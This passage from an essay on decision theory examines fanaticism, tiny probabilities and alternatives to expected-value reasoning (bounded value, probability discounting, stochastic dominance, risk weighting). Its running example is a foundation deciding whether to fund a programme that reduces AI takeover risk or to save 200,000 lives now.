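Robin Hanson suggested correcting for how rarely anyone can affect so many people. If the mugger's story is true, his victim's choice decides the fate of N others. Hardly anybody in so large a population could be in that position, so the victim should start by giving the story a probability of about 1/N. Multiplying N lives by 1/N leaves one life, no matter what N is. Evidence that favoured the story by a million to one would raise this to a million lives, and threatening even more than 3^^^3 people would make no difference. Yudkowsky finds this an odd state of mind but has no better proposal.

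The eight billion people alive today would have unusual leverage too, if a vast future depended on them. They would be slightly less than one in a million of 10^16 people, or about one in 10^42 of 10^52. Applying these fractions as a penalty to the programme gives:

10^11 × (8 × 10^9 / 10^16) = 80,000 lives

10^47 × (8 × 10^9 / 10^52) = 80,000 lives

The size of the future cancels out, and each figure is the same as when only people now alive count. Evidence that favoured a vast future by a hundred to one would raise either figure to 8 million, so the penalty doesn't make the argument hopeless. But a large figure would then require evidence, where before the size of the future was enough. The penalty closely resembles the doomsday argument, and the rival principle that cancels that argument would cancel the penalty too.

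### Not knowing whether it helps

All these figures assume the programme lowers the risk. One reader of Thornley's essay objected that a small chance of averting doom comes with a small chance of causing it. Most people in AI safety think some respected projects are making things worse, but they disagree about which ones. A programme might raise the risk, for example, by making AI systems reliable enough for companies to release them sooner.

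Let q be the probability that the programme lowers the risk by one in 100,000, and suppose that otherwise it raises the risk by the same amount. The expected reduction in risk is then (2q − 1) × 10^−5. If q is 60 per cent, every figure for the programme falls to a fifth of its value. Under constant risk, the programme then saves 200,000 lives even when the two futures differ by 1, which only ties with the alternative. If q is 50.1 per cent, it saves 2,000. But with 10^16 lives at stake, the programme saves 200 million at 50.1 per cent, and it would match the alternative at 50.0001 per cent. The larger the future, the more the decision depends on a difference between q and 50 per cent that is far too small for anyone to detect.

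Balfour's mugger exploits this after Pascal has paid for the pint. He warns Pascal that every choice he makes affects the risk of extinction. Driving to one shop takes him past a diplomatic building, where he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that his custom might keep the shop open until some future leader shops there, and that its calming blue packaging might then keep the leader from making a rash decision. He hopes that such stories cancel out. The mugger replies that they are unlikely to cancel exactly, and that with 10^16 lives at stake, the slightest imbalance outweighs Pascal's interest in the groceries.

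Saving lives now has the same problem. Bostrom argues that if a billion people were saved, the indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the direct benefit. If the future holds 10^16 lives, a change in existential risk of one in 50 billion would matter as much as the 200,000 lives the alternative would save. Those people and their children might make the world slightly more stable or slightly less so, and nobody can say which. A donor who counts the distant future therefore can't treat the value of saving them as certain when comparing it with the programme.

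## Test whether the conclusion is fanatical

If 10^52 lives are at stake, cutting takeover risk by one in 5 × 10^46 is worth as much as saving 200,000 people for certain. Philosophers call a result like that fanatical, and many people take it as a sign that the method has gone wrong.

### What fanaticism means

*Fanaticism* is the thesis that for every finite good x and every probability p above zero, however small, there is a finite good y so large that a chance p of y, and otherwise nothing, is better than x for certain. A matching thesis about losses holds that any sure loss is better than a tiny chance of some large enough loss.

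Expected-value reasoning implies fanaticism if value has no upper limit. Let v(x) be the value of the sure good and p the gamble's chance of winning. If the prize y is worth more than v(x)/p, then p × v(y) is greater than v(x), so the gamble has the higher expected value. If the sure good is 200,000 lives and p is 10^−30, any prize above 2 × 10^35 lives is enough. On the total view there is always such a prize in principle, because each extra good life adds the same amount. If value has a limit, the proof fails, because there may be no prize large enough. For example, a sure good worth more than half the limit has a higher expected value than a 50% chance of any prize.

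Pascal could answer his mugger by trusting him less as the promises grew. That answer doesn't help here, because the definition of fanaticism fixes the probability first and takes it as correct.

Ordinary caution about small risks isn't fanatical. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) describes a woman with a slight cough, probably an allergy, who misses her mother's birthday party to avoid the risk of giving her grandfather COVID-19. Fanaticism is the claim that such sacrifices are worth making however small the chance of harm, provided enough is at stake.

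*In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) gives a far more extreme case. A donor can spend 2,000 dollars on bed nets and certainly prevent one death from malaria. The same money could go to research on running minds on positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the distant future. The research will almost certainly achieve nothing, but it might allow infinitely many blissful lives. Expected value favours the research even if its chance of success is one in 10^100, and a large enough finite number of lives would give the same result. Wilkinson adds that a view based on average welfare has the same problem as the total view if there is no limit to how good a single life can be.

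### A chain of attractive trades

It is tempting to reject fanaticism at once. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why that is harder than it looks. On your deathbed, God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but works only 99.9 per cent of the time. You accept, and he offers another swap on the same terms, with ten times as many years and a chance 0.1 per cent lower than before. He goes on making offers:

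| Trades accepted | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | Less than 1 in 10^21 |

After 50,000 trades, you will almost certainly die that night, even though you started with a sure year of life and each trade looked excellent.

You could stop early, perhaps after 100 trades. But wherever you stop, you refuse a trade that offers ten times as much life for the loss of a thousandth of your chance.

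The argument is general. Start with any sure good, and suppose that a large enough increase in the prize can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. A finite number of slight falls brings the probability as low as you like. If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then the last gamble is better than the sure good you started with. So every theory must have at least one of three features:

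- *Recklessness*: it accepts arbitrarily long odds for a large enough prize. This is very nearly the same as fanaticism.
- *Timidity*: in some cases no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a slight fall in its probability.
- *Non-transitivity*: a series of improvements can end in something no better than the start.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about non-transitivity, which has a large literature of its own. The obvious practical problem is that non-transitive preferences leave you open to exploitation. If you think each trade is an improvement but would pay to exchange the last ticket for the first, the devil can take you through the same trades repeatedly and collect a fee each time.

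### What timidity costs

Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives, and a timid person would not exchange it for a 9.9 per cent chance of saving any number of lives, however large. Now suppose the raffle changes in steps. After the first step, winning saves 10,000 lives in 99 cases out of 100 and 999 in the remaining case. After the second, it saves 100,000 or 998, with the same odds. Each step multiplies the likely prize by ten and lowers the very unlikely one by one life. After 1,000 steps, the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and otherwise saves nobody. The timid person refused this gamble, so they must reject at least one of the steps.

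Timidity can also produce strange choices at ordinary odds. Suppose a theory is timid because the value of extra years levels off, and ten billion happy years come very close to the limit. You have to choose between two bets on a fair coin. The first gives ten billion happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. On this theory, the first bet can be better, even though the second offers 10^70 times as many happy years on heads and adds only one second of misery on tails.

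A theory with a limit on value can still favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was good too, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was good, the world is already close to the limit, and helping everyone alive adds almost nothing. If the conspiracy theory is true, helping a few people adds much more. So the theory may favour a policy that helps a few people, and does so only if the conspiracy theory is true, over one that would almost certainly help everyone alive.

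### What recklessness costs

The *St Petersburg game* is an old puzzle about gambles with no limit on the prize. Somebody tosses a coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, the game saves 2 lives. If it happens on the second, the game saves 4, on the third 8, and so on. The expected number of lives saved is:

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

This sum is infinite, even though the game has a three-in-four chance of saving at most four lives. Someone who maximises expected lives saved should prefer playing it to saving a billion people for certain. And however many lives the game saved, they would give up that result to play again.

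That conflicts with the very plausible principle that if one gamble is better than every possible outcome of another, it is the better gamble. If A and B are separate St Petersburg games, A is better than any result B could have, so the principle implies that A is better than B, even though both have the same odds and payoffs.

Beckstead and Thomas show that any reckless theory, not just expected value, allows a game of this kind. On such a theory, there is a prize so large that a one-in-two chance of it beats some sure good, a second prize so large that a one-in-four chance of it beats getting the first for certain, and so on. A game that offers a one-in-two chance of the first prize, a one-in-four chance of the second, a one-in-eight chance of the third, without end, is better than each of its outcomes. To avoid this result, a reckless theory would have to deny that one gamble is at least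 as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

Reckless people also become obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of some finite good beats a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite good must beat it too. Suppose people in the far future are nearly certain that infinite value is impossible. They could use their resources to build a utopia, but if they are reckless, they will probably spend nearly everything on an endless search for infinite value. The practical effect may be smaller for people today, since a civilisation that survives and flourishes is more likely to find infinite value if there is any. But their reasons for acting would still be odd. For example, the main reason not to smoke might be that a longer life gives someone more time to discover how to make yours infinitely good.

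Thinking that recklessness is probably wrong may not be enough to avoid it. Some philosophers treat uncertainty about ethics like any other uncertainty and maximise expected utility across moral theories. If they also prefer any option that some of their theories favour and none opposes, their overall utility must be a weighted sum of the utilities in each theory. A sum with one unlimited term is itself unlimited, so even slight confidence in a reckless theory makes a person reckless. Beckstead and Thomas note that one can equally see this as a reason not to handle moral uncertainty that way.

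They also suggest that the intuition against recklessness may be unreliable. Nobody can picture 10^50 lives, and in real life an offer of that size would be a good reason to suspect a trick. Both points weaken the intuition, but neither solves the St Petersburg game, which is a problem for the theory even when everyone believes the coin is fair.

### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks denying it is worse. His first argument is a continuum argument with the same structure as the devil's trades. A critic can answer it only by being timid or by giving up transitivity.

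The second argument relies on *scale independence*, the principle that if one gamble is better than another, it stays better when every payoff in both is multiplied by the same number. Suppose fanaticism is false because a one-in-a-million chance of a prize, however large, is never better than saving 1,000 lives for certain. Dividing every payoff by 1,000 shows that no prize at those odds is better than saving one life, and dividing again shows that none is better than curing a headache. But at some higher probability, perhaps 99 per cent, a large enough prize beats a sure good, and multiplying the payoffs shows that a large enough prize can then beat any sure good. So there must be a probability between one in a million and 99 per cent just above which a large enough prize is better than saving a billion lives for certain, and just below which no prize is better than curing a headache.

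A critic can reject scale independence. Many people would prefer an even chance of 3 dollars to a sure dollar, but few would prefer an even chance of 3 million to a sure million, because the second and third million change a life less than the first. This reason applies much less clearly to saving lives, since the billionth person saved gains as much as the first.

Wilkinson next argues that denying fanaticism makes choices depend on ancient history. Suppose the value of a world with n good lives is n/(n + 1 million), which never reaches 1. A donor can create 100,000 good lives for certain or take an even chance of creating 210,000. If nobody else ever lives, the sure option is worth 0.091 and the gamble 0.087. If ten million people lived well in ancient Egypt, the sure option adds 0.00082 and the gamble adds 0.00085. So the donor would need to know how many people lived well in ancient Egypt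 before choosing, although nothing they do can affect that number.

Some limits on value avoid this. In Russell's example, n good lives are worth −2^(−n). Zero lives are worth −1, one is worth −0.5, two are worth −0.25, and the total never rises above 0. Adding the same known past to both options then never changes which is better. But if each miserable life lowers n by one, ten miserable lives alone are worth −1,024 and twenty about −1 million, so the view is fanatical about losses. Someone who held it would care little about vast happy futures but might give up everything to avoid a tiny chance that an AI-run future contained vast suffering. Russell proves that, under several further assumptions about risk and value, any view on which a known past never matters must be fanatical about gains, losses or both.

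Beckstead and Thomas have a related argument in which the distant facts are uncertain. Here it is with invented numbers:

| | 99.9% chance | 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 creates | 1 trillion lives | 0 |
| Option 2 creates | 0 | 1,000 lives |
| A distant galaxy contains | 1,000 lives | 0 |
| Total with option 1 | 1 trillion and 1,000 | 0 |
| Total with option 2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Option 1 is obviously better because it offers a far greater chance of creating far more people. But someone too timid to give up 1,000 certain lives for a 99.9 per cent chance of any larger number can't prefer option 1 once they count the distant galaxy. A critic may accept that the ranking depends on the distant galaxy and point out that the case is contrived, because the distant people exist only when option 1 succeeds.

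Wilkinson's last argument removes that coincidence. Archaeologists know much less about the ancient Indus Valley than about Egypt. If a donor is uncertain enough about how good or bad life there was, adding that uncertainty to both options can make a long shot at least as likely as the sure thing to reach any given level of total value, and more likely to reach some levels. That seems enough to make the long shot better. Yet if archaeologists settled the facts, an anti-fanatical donor who thinks a known past is irrelevant would not prefer the long shot, whatever the facts were. The donor already knows this, but has to prefer the long shot until somebody does the years of research. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

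### The same principles turned against fanaticism

Russell finds neither the distant-galaxy argument nor the Indus Valley argument persuasive, because the general principles behind them also count against fanaticism. His proofs use the St Petersburg game.

The distant-galaxy argument gets its appeal from the idea that whatever happens far away, if our choice can't affect it, should make no difference to which option is better. Let G be the number of lives a St Petersburg game creates, and toss one extra coin. Three lotteries then pay as follows:

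| Lottery | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | G | G |
| X | 1 | 2G − 1 |
| Y | 2G − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2G | 2G |
| W twice | 2G | 2G |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of creating 3, a 1/8 chance of creating 7, and so on. W has the same probabilities but creates one more life in each case, so it is better than X, and for the same reason better than Y. If distant events are irrelevant, W both here and in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the two combinations create the same number of lives, however the coins land.

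So either distant events sometimes matter or the number of lives isn't all that counts. A defender of fanaticism can limit the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, which avoids the contradiction and still supports the distant-galaxy argument. Russell asks what would justify the limit. The idea that distant events shouldn't affect our choices seems just as plausible for gambles with infinitely many outcomes.

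His objection to the Indus Valley argument is more damaging. That argument assumes that if one option would be no better than another whatever you learned, it is no better now. If fanaticism is true, there can be two separate St Petersburg-style games, one of which is better because its prizes are slightly higher. But once you learn that game's result, you know it gives only some finite prize, and the other game, still unplayed, is better than any such prize. So the first game is better now, even though it would be no better once you learned its result, whatever that was. This contradicts the assumption, so the assumption rules out fanaticism instead of supporting it. A defender could limit the assumption to questions with finitely many possible answers, but then the original argument no longer works.

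In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson replies to Russell and Zach Goodsell that the argument from ancient Egypt is still compelling. Russell doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true, but his results remove one of its attractions, that it seemed to follow from a few simple rules that work everywhere.

### Whether reason can forbid it

Even if fanaticism isn't required, taking long shots may still be permissible. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney, 2023) argues that a general rule against taking them is untenable.

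He first points out that real choices are rarely between a sure thing and a long shot. A voter slightly raises a candidate's chance of winning, which may already be close to a half. The hypothetical billion-dollar programme likewise lowers the chance of takeover from 10 per cent to 9.999 per cent. A rule meant to block the astronomical argument must cover such cases, so it would have to rank some sure improvement above some small shift in probability, no matter how good or bad the outcomes are.

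Tarsney proves that this rule leads in a circle. Here is the smallest useful version, with three equally likely states of the world and outcomes in units of good:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| After one trade | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| After two trades | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| After three trades | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each trade adds one unit in every state and takes away four units in one state. Someone who always prefers a sure extra unit to a one-in-three shift in probability accepts all three trades and ends with 3 units for certain instead of 4.

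The same circle can be built with probabilities much smaller than one in three, but it takes more trades. Suppose a donor always prefers saving 200,000 more people for certain to any shift of one in 100,000 in probability. The donor starts with 20,000,200,000 people saved for certain and makes 100,000 trades across 100,000 equally likely states. Each trade saves 200,000 more people in every state but loses about 20 billion in one state, a different one each time. At the end, the donor has saved exactly 20 billion people for certain, 200,000 fewer than at the start.

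The proof assumes that preferences never run in a circle, that a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, and that any outcome could be improved. Tarsney thinks a critic would do best to reject the first assumption, partly because the circles can be very long. Someone who ignores only shifts in probability below 10^−15 could go through at least 10^15 trades before returning to the start, so nobody could easily exploit them. He still considers circular preferences a very serious drawback.

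His result does not show that fanaticism is true. With stronger assumptions, including the contested assumption that a rational person can rank every pair of gambles, he derives only a weak form of it, which is compatible with a limit on value. He recommends that people who dislike fanaticism take a middle position, with no settled preference between a sure good and a long shot, so that reason requires neither. Such a person could refuse long shots for a very long time, as long as they remembered their earlier choices and stopped before the last trade in the circle. For a foundation choosing between the safety programme and saving lives now, this may mean that either choice is rational, which would not help it decide between them.

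### Doubling the world, again and again

In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, about a related gamble, a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world and a 49 per cent chance of making it all disappear. Bankman-Fried said he would play, with some caveats. Cowen objected that repeated play would lead to nothing, and Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

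Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02:

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Size of the world if it is | Expected size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 × 10^−30 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.2 |

Someone who maximises expected value should prefer 100 rounds to ten, and 101 to 100, so there is no best place to stop. Playing another round looks right at every step, but never stopping is the worst policy available because it loses everything with probability 1.

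Expected value is often defended as doing best in the long run, which is true when the stakes are small and separate. At the odds in Bankman-Fried's game, 10,000 independent bets, each risking a ten-thousandth of the world, would produce a gain of about 2 per cent, give or take 1 per cent, and the world would end up larger about 98 times in 100. But every round of his game stakes everything, so the first loss ends the game and no later wins can make up for it.

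Developing more powerful AI could resemble that game if each new generation of systems brought large benefits and some chance of takeover. Paying for safety is different because, if the billion-dollar programme fails, the foundation has lost the 200,000 lives it could have saved, which is terrible, but the world is still intact. So the doubling game is a stronger argument against accepting a high risk of takeover in pursuit of a very good future than against spending money to reduce that risk.

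### Does the case for AI safety depend on fanaticism?

The proof shows that expected-value reasoning is fanatical when value is unlimited. Whether the case for reducing AI risk relies on that fanaticism is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much the work reduces that risk.

If the billion-dollar programme cuts the risk by one in 100,000, it matches saving 200,000 people for certain once 20 billion lives are at stake, only two and a half times the present population. A donor who values each good life equally up to a trillion, and thinks any further lives add nothing, isn't fanatical. Even if the human-run and AI-run futures differ in value by 0.2 instead of 1, this donor would value the programme at 2 million lives, ten times the alternative, provided the future could hold at least a trillion. The donor might reasonably doubt the forecast, the one in 100,000 or whether to count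 future people, but those objections are separate from fanaticism.

If the programme cuts the risk by only 2 × 10^−11, the low figure based on *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the donor who gives no extra weight to lives beyond a trillion would value it at no more than 20 lives. To prefer it to the alternative, a donor would have to give weight to about 10^16 lives or more at those odds. The claim that *even the tiniest* cut in risk outweighs almost any other good depends on a far more extreme form of this reasoning.

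But the astronomical argument does not need fanaticism in the strict sense, which is a claim about every probability above zero. Suppose someone places no value on additional lives beyond 10^60. At odds of one in 10^61, no number of lives would lead them to give up saving one life for certain, so they are not fanatical. They would still accept Bostrom's calculation in full, because it involves only 10^52 lives. Refuting fanaticism is therefore not enough to refute the argument. A critic also has to say at what point extra lives stop adding value, or which probabilities are too small to count. That limit has to exclude a risk reduction of one in 5 × 10^46 without also excluding asteroid surveys and a fair amount of AI safety work.

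## Compare the alternatives to maximising expected value

Several rules might let us accept ordinary long shots but reject the most extreme ones. None avoids the paradox described by Beckstead and Thomas, so each is reckless, timid or non-transitive. To compare them, suppose a foundation is choosing between the billion-dollar safety programme and saving 200,000 lives now, the risk of a takeover is 10 per cent, and the AI-run future is worth nothing.

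### Put a limit on value

On a bounded view, extra good lives add less and less, and no population can bring the total above a fixed limit. One simple formula is:

value of n good lives = L × n / (n + L)

Here L is the limit. While n is far below L, each life adds about 1, and once n is far above it, further lives add almost nothing. With L at a trillion, the formula gives:

| Good lives | Value |
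|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 10^11 | 91 billion |
| 10^12 | 500 billion |
| 10^16 | 999.9 billion |
| 10^52 | 1,000 billion |

Without a limit, 10^52 lives would be 10^36 times as good as 10^16. On this view, 10^52 lives are only 0.01 per cent better, so the number of galaxies humanity could settle hardly matters.

Cutting the risk by one in 100,000 is then worth about 10 million lives, whichever estimate is right. Saving 200,000 people is worth less than before, because if humans keep control, the total will end up close to the limit with or without those 200,000. Their lives add much only if AI takes over, so at a 10 per cent risk they count for about 20,000 lives. The programme is therefore worth 500 times as much, and any cut in risk larger than one in 50 million would be worth more than saving the 200,000.

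This has an odd result when the world is safer. If the risk of takeover were one in a million, saving 200,000 people would count for about 0.2 of a life. Cutting that risk by one in 100 billion would count for 10 lives, so the foundation should let 200,000 people die to make a tiny risk very slightly smaller.

Defenders of a limit on utility can appeal to a common intuition about gambles. Most people would probably refuse to give up a guarantee of the happy future that Moorhouse and MacAskill describe for a 0.1 per cent chance of an even better one and a 99.9 per cent chance of painless extinction. Standard theory also supports a limit. *Tiny probabilities of great value* notes that the standard axioms for expected utility typically require limits on utility, the number that represents how strongly a person prefers an outcome. Someone could accept that value itself is unlimited and still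 have preferences that level off.

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi raise two objections. The first concerns lives that nobody on Earth can affect. If the universe already contains a vast amount of value, anything humanity adds is a small change, and a curve is almost straight over a small change. Suppose distant civilisations already contain 10^60 good lives. By the formula above, adding 10^52 more would then improve the universe about 10^36 times as much as adding 10^16. The ratio would be about the same if there were no limit, so the foundation would be back to maximising expected value.

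This objection depends on the shape of the curve. MacAskill and Assadi illustrate bounded value with the hyperbolic tangent, which levels off much faster. If its limit is a trillion, adding 10^52 lives is still hardly better than adding 10^16, however many lives exist elsewhere. A defender of bounded value could choose such a curve, but would need a reason besides avoiding the objection.

In their second objection, MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future that uses the whole solar system to keep a huge number of beings in agony. A new technology would either end civilisation painlessly before this begins or make the same future ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, using the technology is right only if the chance of a painless end is above 90 per cent. (The paper gives "less than 0.1", which seems to reverse the two chances.) On a view that also limits how bad things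 can get, the original future might already be close to the worst possible total. The larger one would then be hardly any worse, so even a 1 per cent chance of a painless end could justify the risk. That seems callous, so they conclude that badness has no limit.

A view that limits how good the future can be but not how bad may favour extinction. By one estimate, humanity could reach about 10^22 star systems. If a happy civilisation around one star is already nearly as good as the best possible future, a universe of suffering could be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best future is good. A one in 10^22 chance that survival leads to such a universe would then outweigh everything good about surviving. The case for the safety programme would depend mainly on whether humans or AI are more likely to create that suffering, and the answer could count against the programme.

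### Ignore tiny probabilities

Probability discounting treats any probability below some threshold as zero and then maximises expected value as usual. Nicholas Smith defended one version in 2014, and Bradley Monton defended another in 2019. The rule gives Pascal a simple answer to his mugger, since he can ignore a chance of one in ten quadrillion whatever the mugger promises.

Suppose the threshold is one in a million. The foundation's programme has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a takeover, so it passes. Now suppose a million donors could fund the programme instead by giving 1,000 dollars each. Each donation has a one in 100 billion chance of preventing a takeover, so under the threshold rule every donor should ignore that chance and spend the money on saving lives now. Together they save 200,000 people. Under the same rule, a single person with the whole billion dollars should have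 funded the programme.

The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to everything the group does together. This works when the contributions add up, as when a million donors build a large research programme. A million people paying the same mugger, by contrast, don't make his story any more likely to be true. But it is often unclear which group counts. The donors' programme may be one of 10,000, some of which may be useless.

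It is also unclear which probabilities the rule should ignore. The chance that one donation prevents a takeover is one in 100 billion, but the chance that humans keep control is about 90 per cent with or without it. Ignoring only unlikely *outcomes* therefore doesn't change the calculation. The tiny difference between the two chances is still multiplied by the size of the future, which favours the donation if the future is large enough. To avoid that result, a discounter must ignore small *differences* in probability, and rules of that kind can lead to the circle of trades that Tarsney described.

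The rule also has trouble with detailed descriptions. If someone distinguishes futures by their exact population, every future may have a probability below one in a million, and the rule would ignore them all. A more careful version ranks outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the two ends, up to a fixed total probability. This version would still count a takeover with a 10 per cent chance, and so would still count the programme. But it could remove a very unlikely forecast of how large the future will be, such as a forecast of 10^52 lives to which a donor might assign a probability of one in a million.

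All these versions can make a person pay for nothing. Suppose a donor with a threshold of one in a million holds a free ticket. There is a one in 1,000 chance that a gate opens, and if it does, the ticket saves 100 lives. The donor also knows that if the gate opens, somebody will offer to swap the ticket for a one in 2,000 chance of saving 10 million lives.

If the gate opens, the donor will accept the exchange, because the new ticket's one in 2,000 chance is above the threshold and it saves 5,000 lives in expectation. But before the gate opens, the whole plan has only a one in 2 million chance of saving anyone, so the donor counts it as worthless. Keeping the original ticket is worth 0.1 of a life, or 500 dollars at 5,000 dollars a life. The donor should therefore pay 250 dollars now to stop anyone making the later offer, even though anyone could keep the original ticket for free by declining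 the exchange.

One fix is for the donor to make a plan at the start and stick to it. The donor would then refuse the exchange after the gate opens, even though someone with the same threshold who faced that choice for the first time would accept it. It is hard to see why an earlier plan should matter so much when 10 million lives are at stake.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* shows that people who accept fanaticism can also be made to pay for nothing. In its example, someone holds a ticket for a slightly improved St Petersburg game. Once the game is over, they will pay 100 dollars to swap its result for a ticket to the ordinary game, because they think an unplayed game is better than any finite result. Foreseeing this, they pay 50 dollars beforehand to make sure they keep the result. The possibility of exploitation is therefore a weak reason to prefer fanaticism to discounting.

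Another version, knowledge-based discounting, has no fixed threshold. People first ignore whatever they know will not happen, then maximise expected value. This rule is only as clear as the idea of knowledge. Nobody knows that AI won't take over, so that possibility stays in the calculation. But asking whether a donor knows that 1,000 dollars won't be what prevents a takeover is much like asking whether someone with a lottery ticket knows that it will lose. If the answer is yes for every ticket, then people "know" that each one will lose, even though one is certain to win.

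### Refuse only what is clearly worse

Suppose one ticket pays 1 dollar if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays 2 dollars if it lands tails. The second ticket pays less on heads, but it offers the same chance of winning at least 1 dollar and a better chance of winning at least 2. It therefore *stochastically dominates* the first, meaning it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value and more likely to reach some level.

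Almost every decision theory forbids choosing a dominated option. In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) asks what follows if rationality requires nothing else. The rule seems far too weak at first, because it allows someone to prefer a 51 per cent chance of saving 10 lives to a 50 per cent chance of saving 1,000. The first option is slightly more likely to save anybody, so it is not dominated.

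But anyone who cares about the total value of the world is also uncertain about things their choice can't affect, such as how many animals have lived and whether their lives were good. This *background uncertainty* can make one option dominate another.

Tarsney's example compares doing nothing with a gamble that has an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. The gamble helps to reach a total of, say, 20 if the background is at least 18 but less than 20 and the gamble wins. It hurts if the background is at least 20 but less than 21 and the gamble loses. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so if the background is spread out evenly enough, the gamble raises the chance of reaching 20. The same reasoning applies to every other total.

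The table adds an invented long shot with almost the same expected value. It has a one in 1,000 chance of saving 1,500 lives and otherwise causes one death. The background is also invented. It is a whole number of lives, most likely zero, and each further life up or down is 10 per cent less likely than the one before. About 95 per cent of the probability therefore lies within 28 lives of zero.

| Total to reach | Do nothing | Even gamble | Long shot |
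|---|---|---|---|
| At least −20 | 94.2% | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| At least 0 | 52.6% | 54.5% | 47.4% |
| At least 20 | 6.4% | 6.8% | 5.9% |
| At least 100 | 0.0014% | 0.0015% | 0.1% |

The even gamble is better than doing nothing in every row, so the rule forbids doing nothing when that gamble is available. The long shot is better than doing nothing only in the last row, so the rule permits either choice. Both gambles have an expected value of about half a life.

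Tarsney calculates thresholds for a background value that has a 95 per cent chance of lying within 500 lives of zero. Suppose an option has a 50 per cent chance of causing one death and a chance p of saving two people. Expected value favours it over doing nothing if p is above 0.25, and dominance requires it if p is above about 0.2523. If the option might save 2,000 people instead of two, the expected-value threshold falls to 0.00025, but the dominance threshold falls only to about 0.003, which is 12 times as high. If extreme background values are more likely, the two dominance thresholds rise to about 0.26 and 0.0095.

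A similar limit applies when the alternative is to save one life for certain. Saving that life raises the chance of reaching a given total only when the background falls short by less than one life. If the middle half of the background's probability covers a range of a billion lives, the chance of such a shortfall is roughly one in a billion. A long shot can raise the chance of reaching any total by at most its own chance of success. If that is well below one in a billion, the rule permits saving the one life, even when the long shot might save 10^52.

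The foundation's alternative saves 200,000 people, so its threshold is about 200,000 times higher. With a background range of a billion lives, the threshold is about one in 5,000, so the rule doesn't require the foundation to fund the programme, which has only a one in 100,000 chance. With a range of a trillion, the threshold falls to about one in 5 million, and the foundation must fund the programme under the rule. The requirement begins at a range of about 20 billion lives.

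The million donors face the same dividing line. Each donor's chance of success is a million times smaller than the foundation's, but so is the number of lives each could otherwise save. The verdict therefore doesn't change when people share the cost, which is an advantage over probability discounting.

Tarsney thinks a range of a billion lives is a safe minimum and that the true figure should be much larger. Nobody knows how big the universe is or how many beings in it can be well or badly off. If the universe is finite, cosmologists have found no upper limit on its size. If it is infinite, the method needs a way to compare infinite totals, and philosophers haven't agreed on one.

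Under this rule, what people owe each other on Earth depends on how little they know about distant galaxies, which is its strangest consequence. If astronomers and biologists learned enough about those galaxies, a foundation that now has to fund the programme might be free to choose. Wilkinson used a similar dependence on ancient history as an argument against people who reject fanaticism, and it is at least as odd here. The rule may also require gambles that look absurd, with chances of one in a billion or less. Tarsney accepts this because he thinks the case against choosing dominated options is much stronger than anyone's intuitions about long shots. If the background really is that uncertain, he sees the result as a discovery about which long shots are worth taking.

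### Give more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that lets people care more about bad outcomes than their probabilities suggest. With two possible outcomes, the risk-weighted value of an option is:

worst outcome + r(p) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

Here p is the chance of the better outcome, and r turns that chance into a weight. If r(p) = p, the result is expected value. A cautious person might use r(p) = p², so that a 50% chance of the better outcome gets a weight of 25%.

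Let N be the number of lives in the human-run future. Without the programme, humans have a 90 per cent chance of keeping control, so a cautious person values the future at 0.81N. The programme raises that chance to 90.001 per cent and the value to 0.810018N, a gain of 1.8 × 10^−5 × N, which is nearly twice the expected-value figure. Saving 200,000 people adds the same amount whichever outcome occurs, so the cautious person counts it in full. The programme then matches saving 200,000 people if about 11 billion lives are at stake, compared with 20 billion under expected value.

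So aversion to bad outcomes can favour reducing the risk of a takeover, but the effect reverses if takeover is likely. If takeover were 90 per cent likely, the same cut would count for only a fifth of its expected value, because a cautious person gives little weight to a small increase in the chance of an unlikely good outcome.

The theory also gives less support to human survival if the human-run future might be terrible. Suppose that future has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 1 and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −1. Its expected value is 0.4, but its risk-weighted value is −1 + 0.49 × 2, or −0.02, which is worse than extinction. A cautious person would then prefer a takeover that leaves an empty universe to one more chance for humanity. A defender can reply that this is too cautious. With p^1.5 in place of p², the same future is worth 0.17. But the theory allows both weights, so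 the case for survival depends uncomfortably on the choice of exponent.

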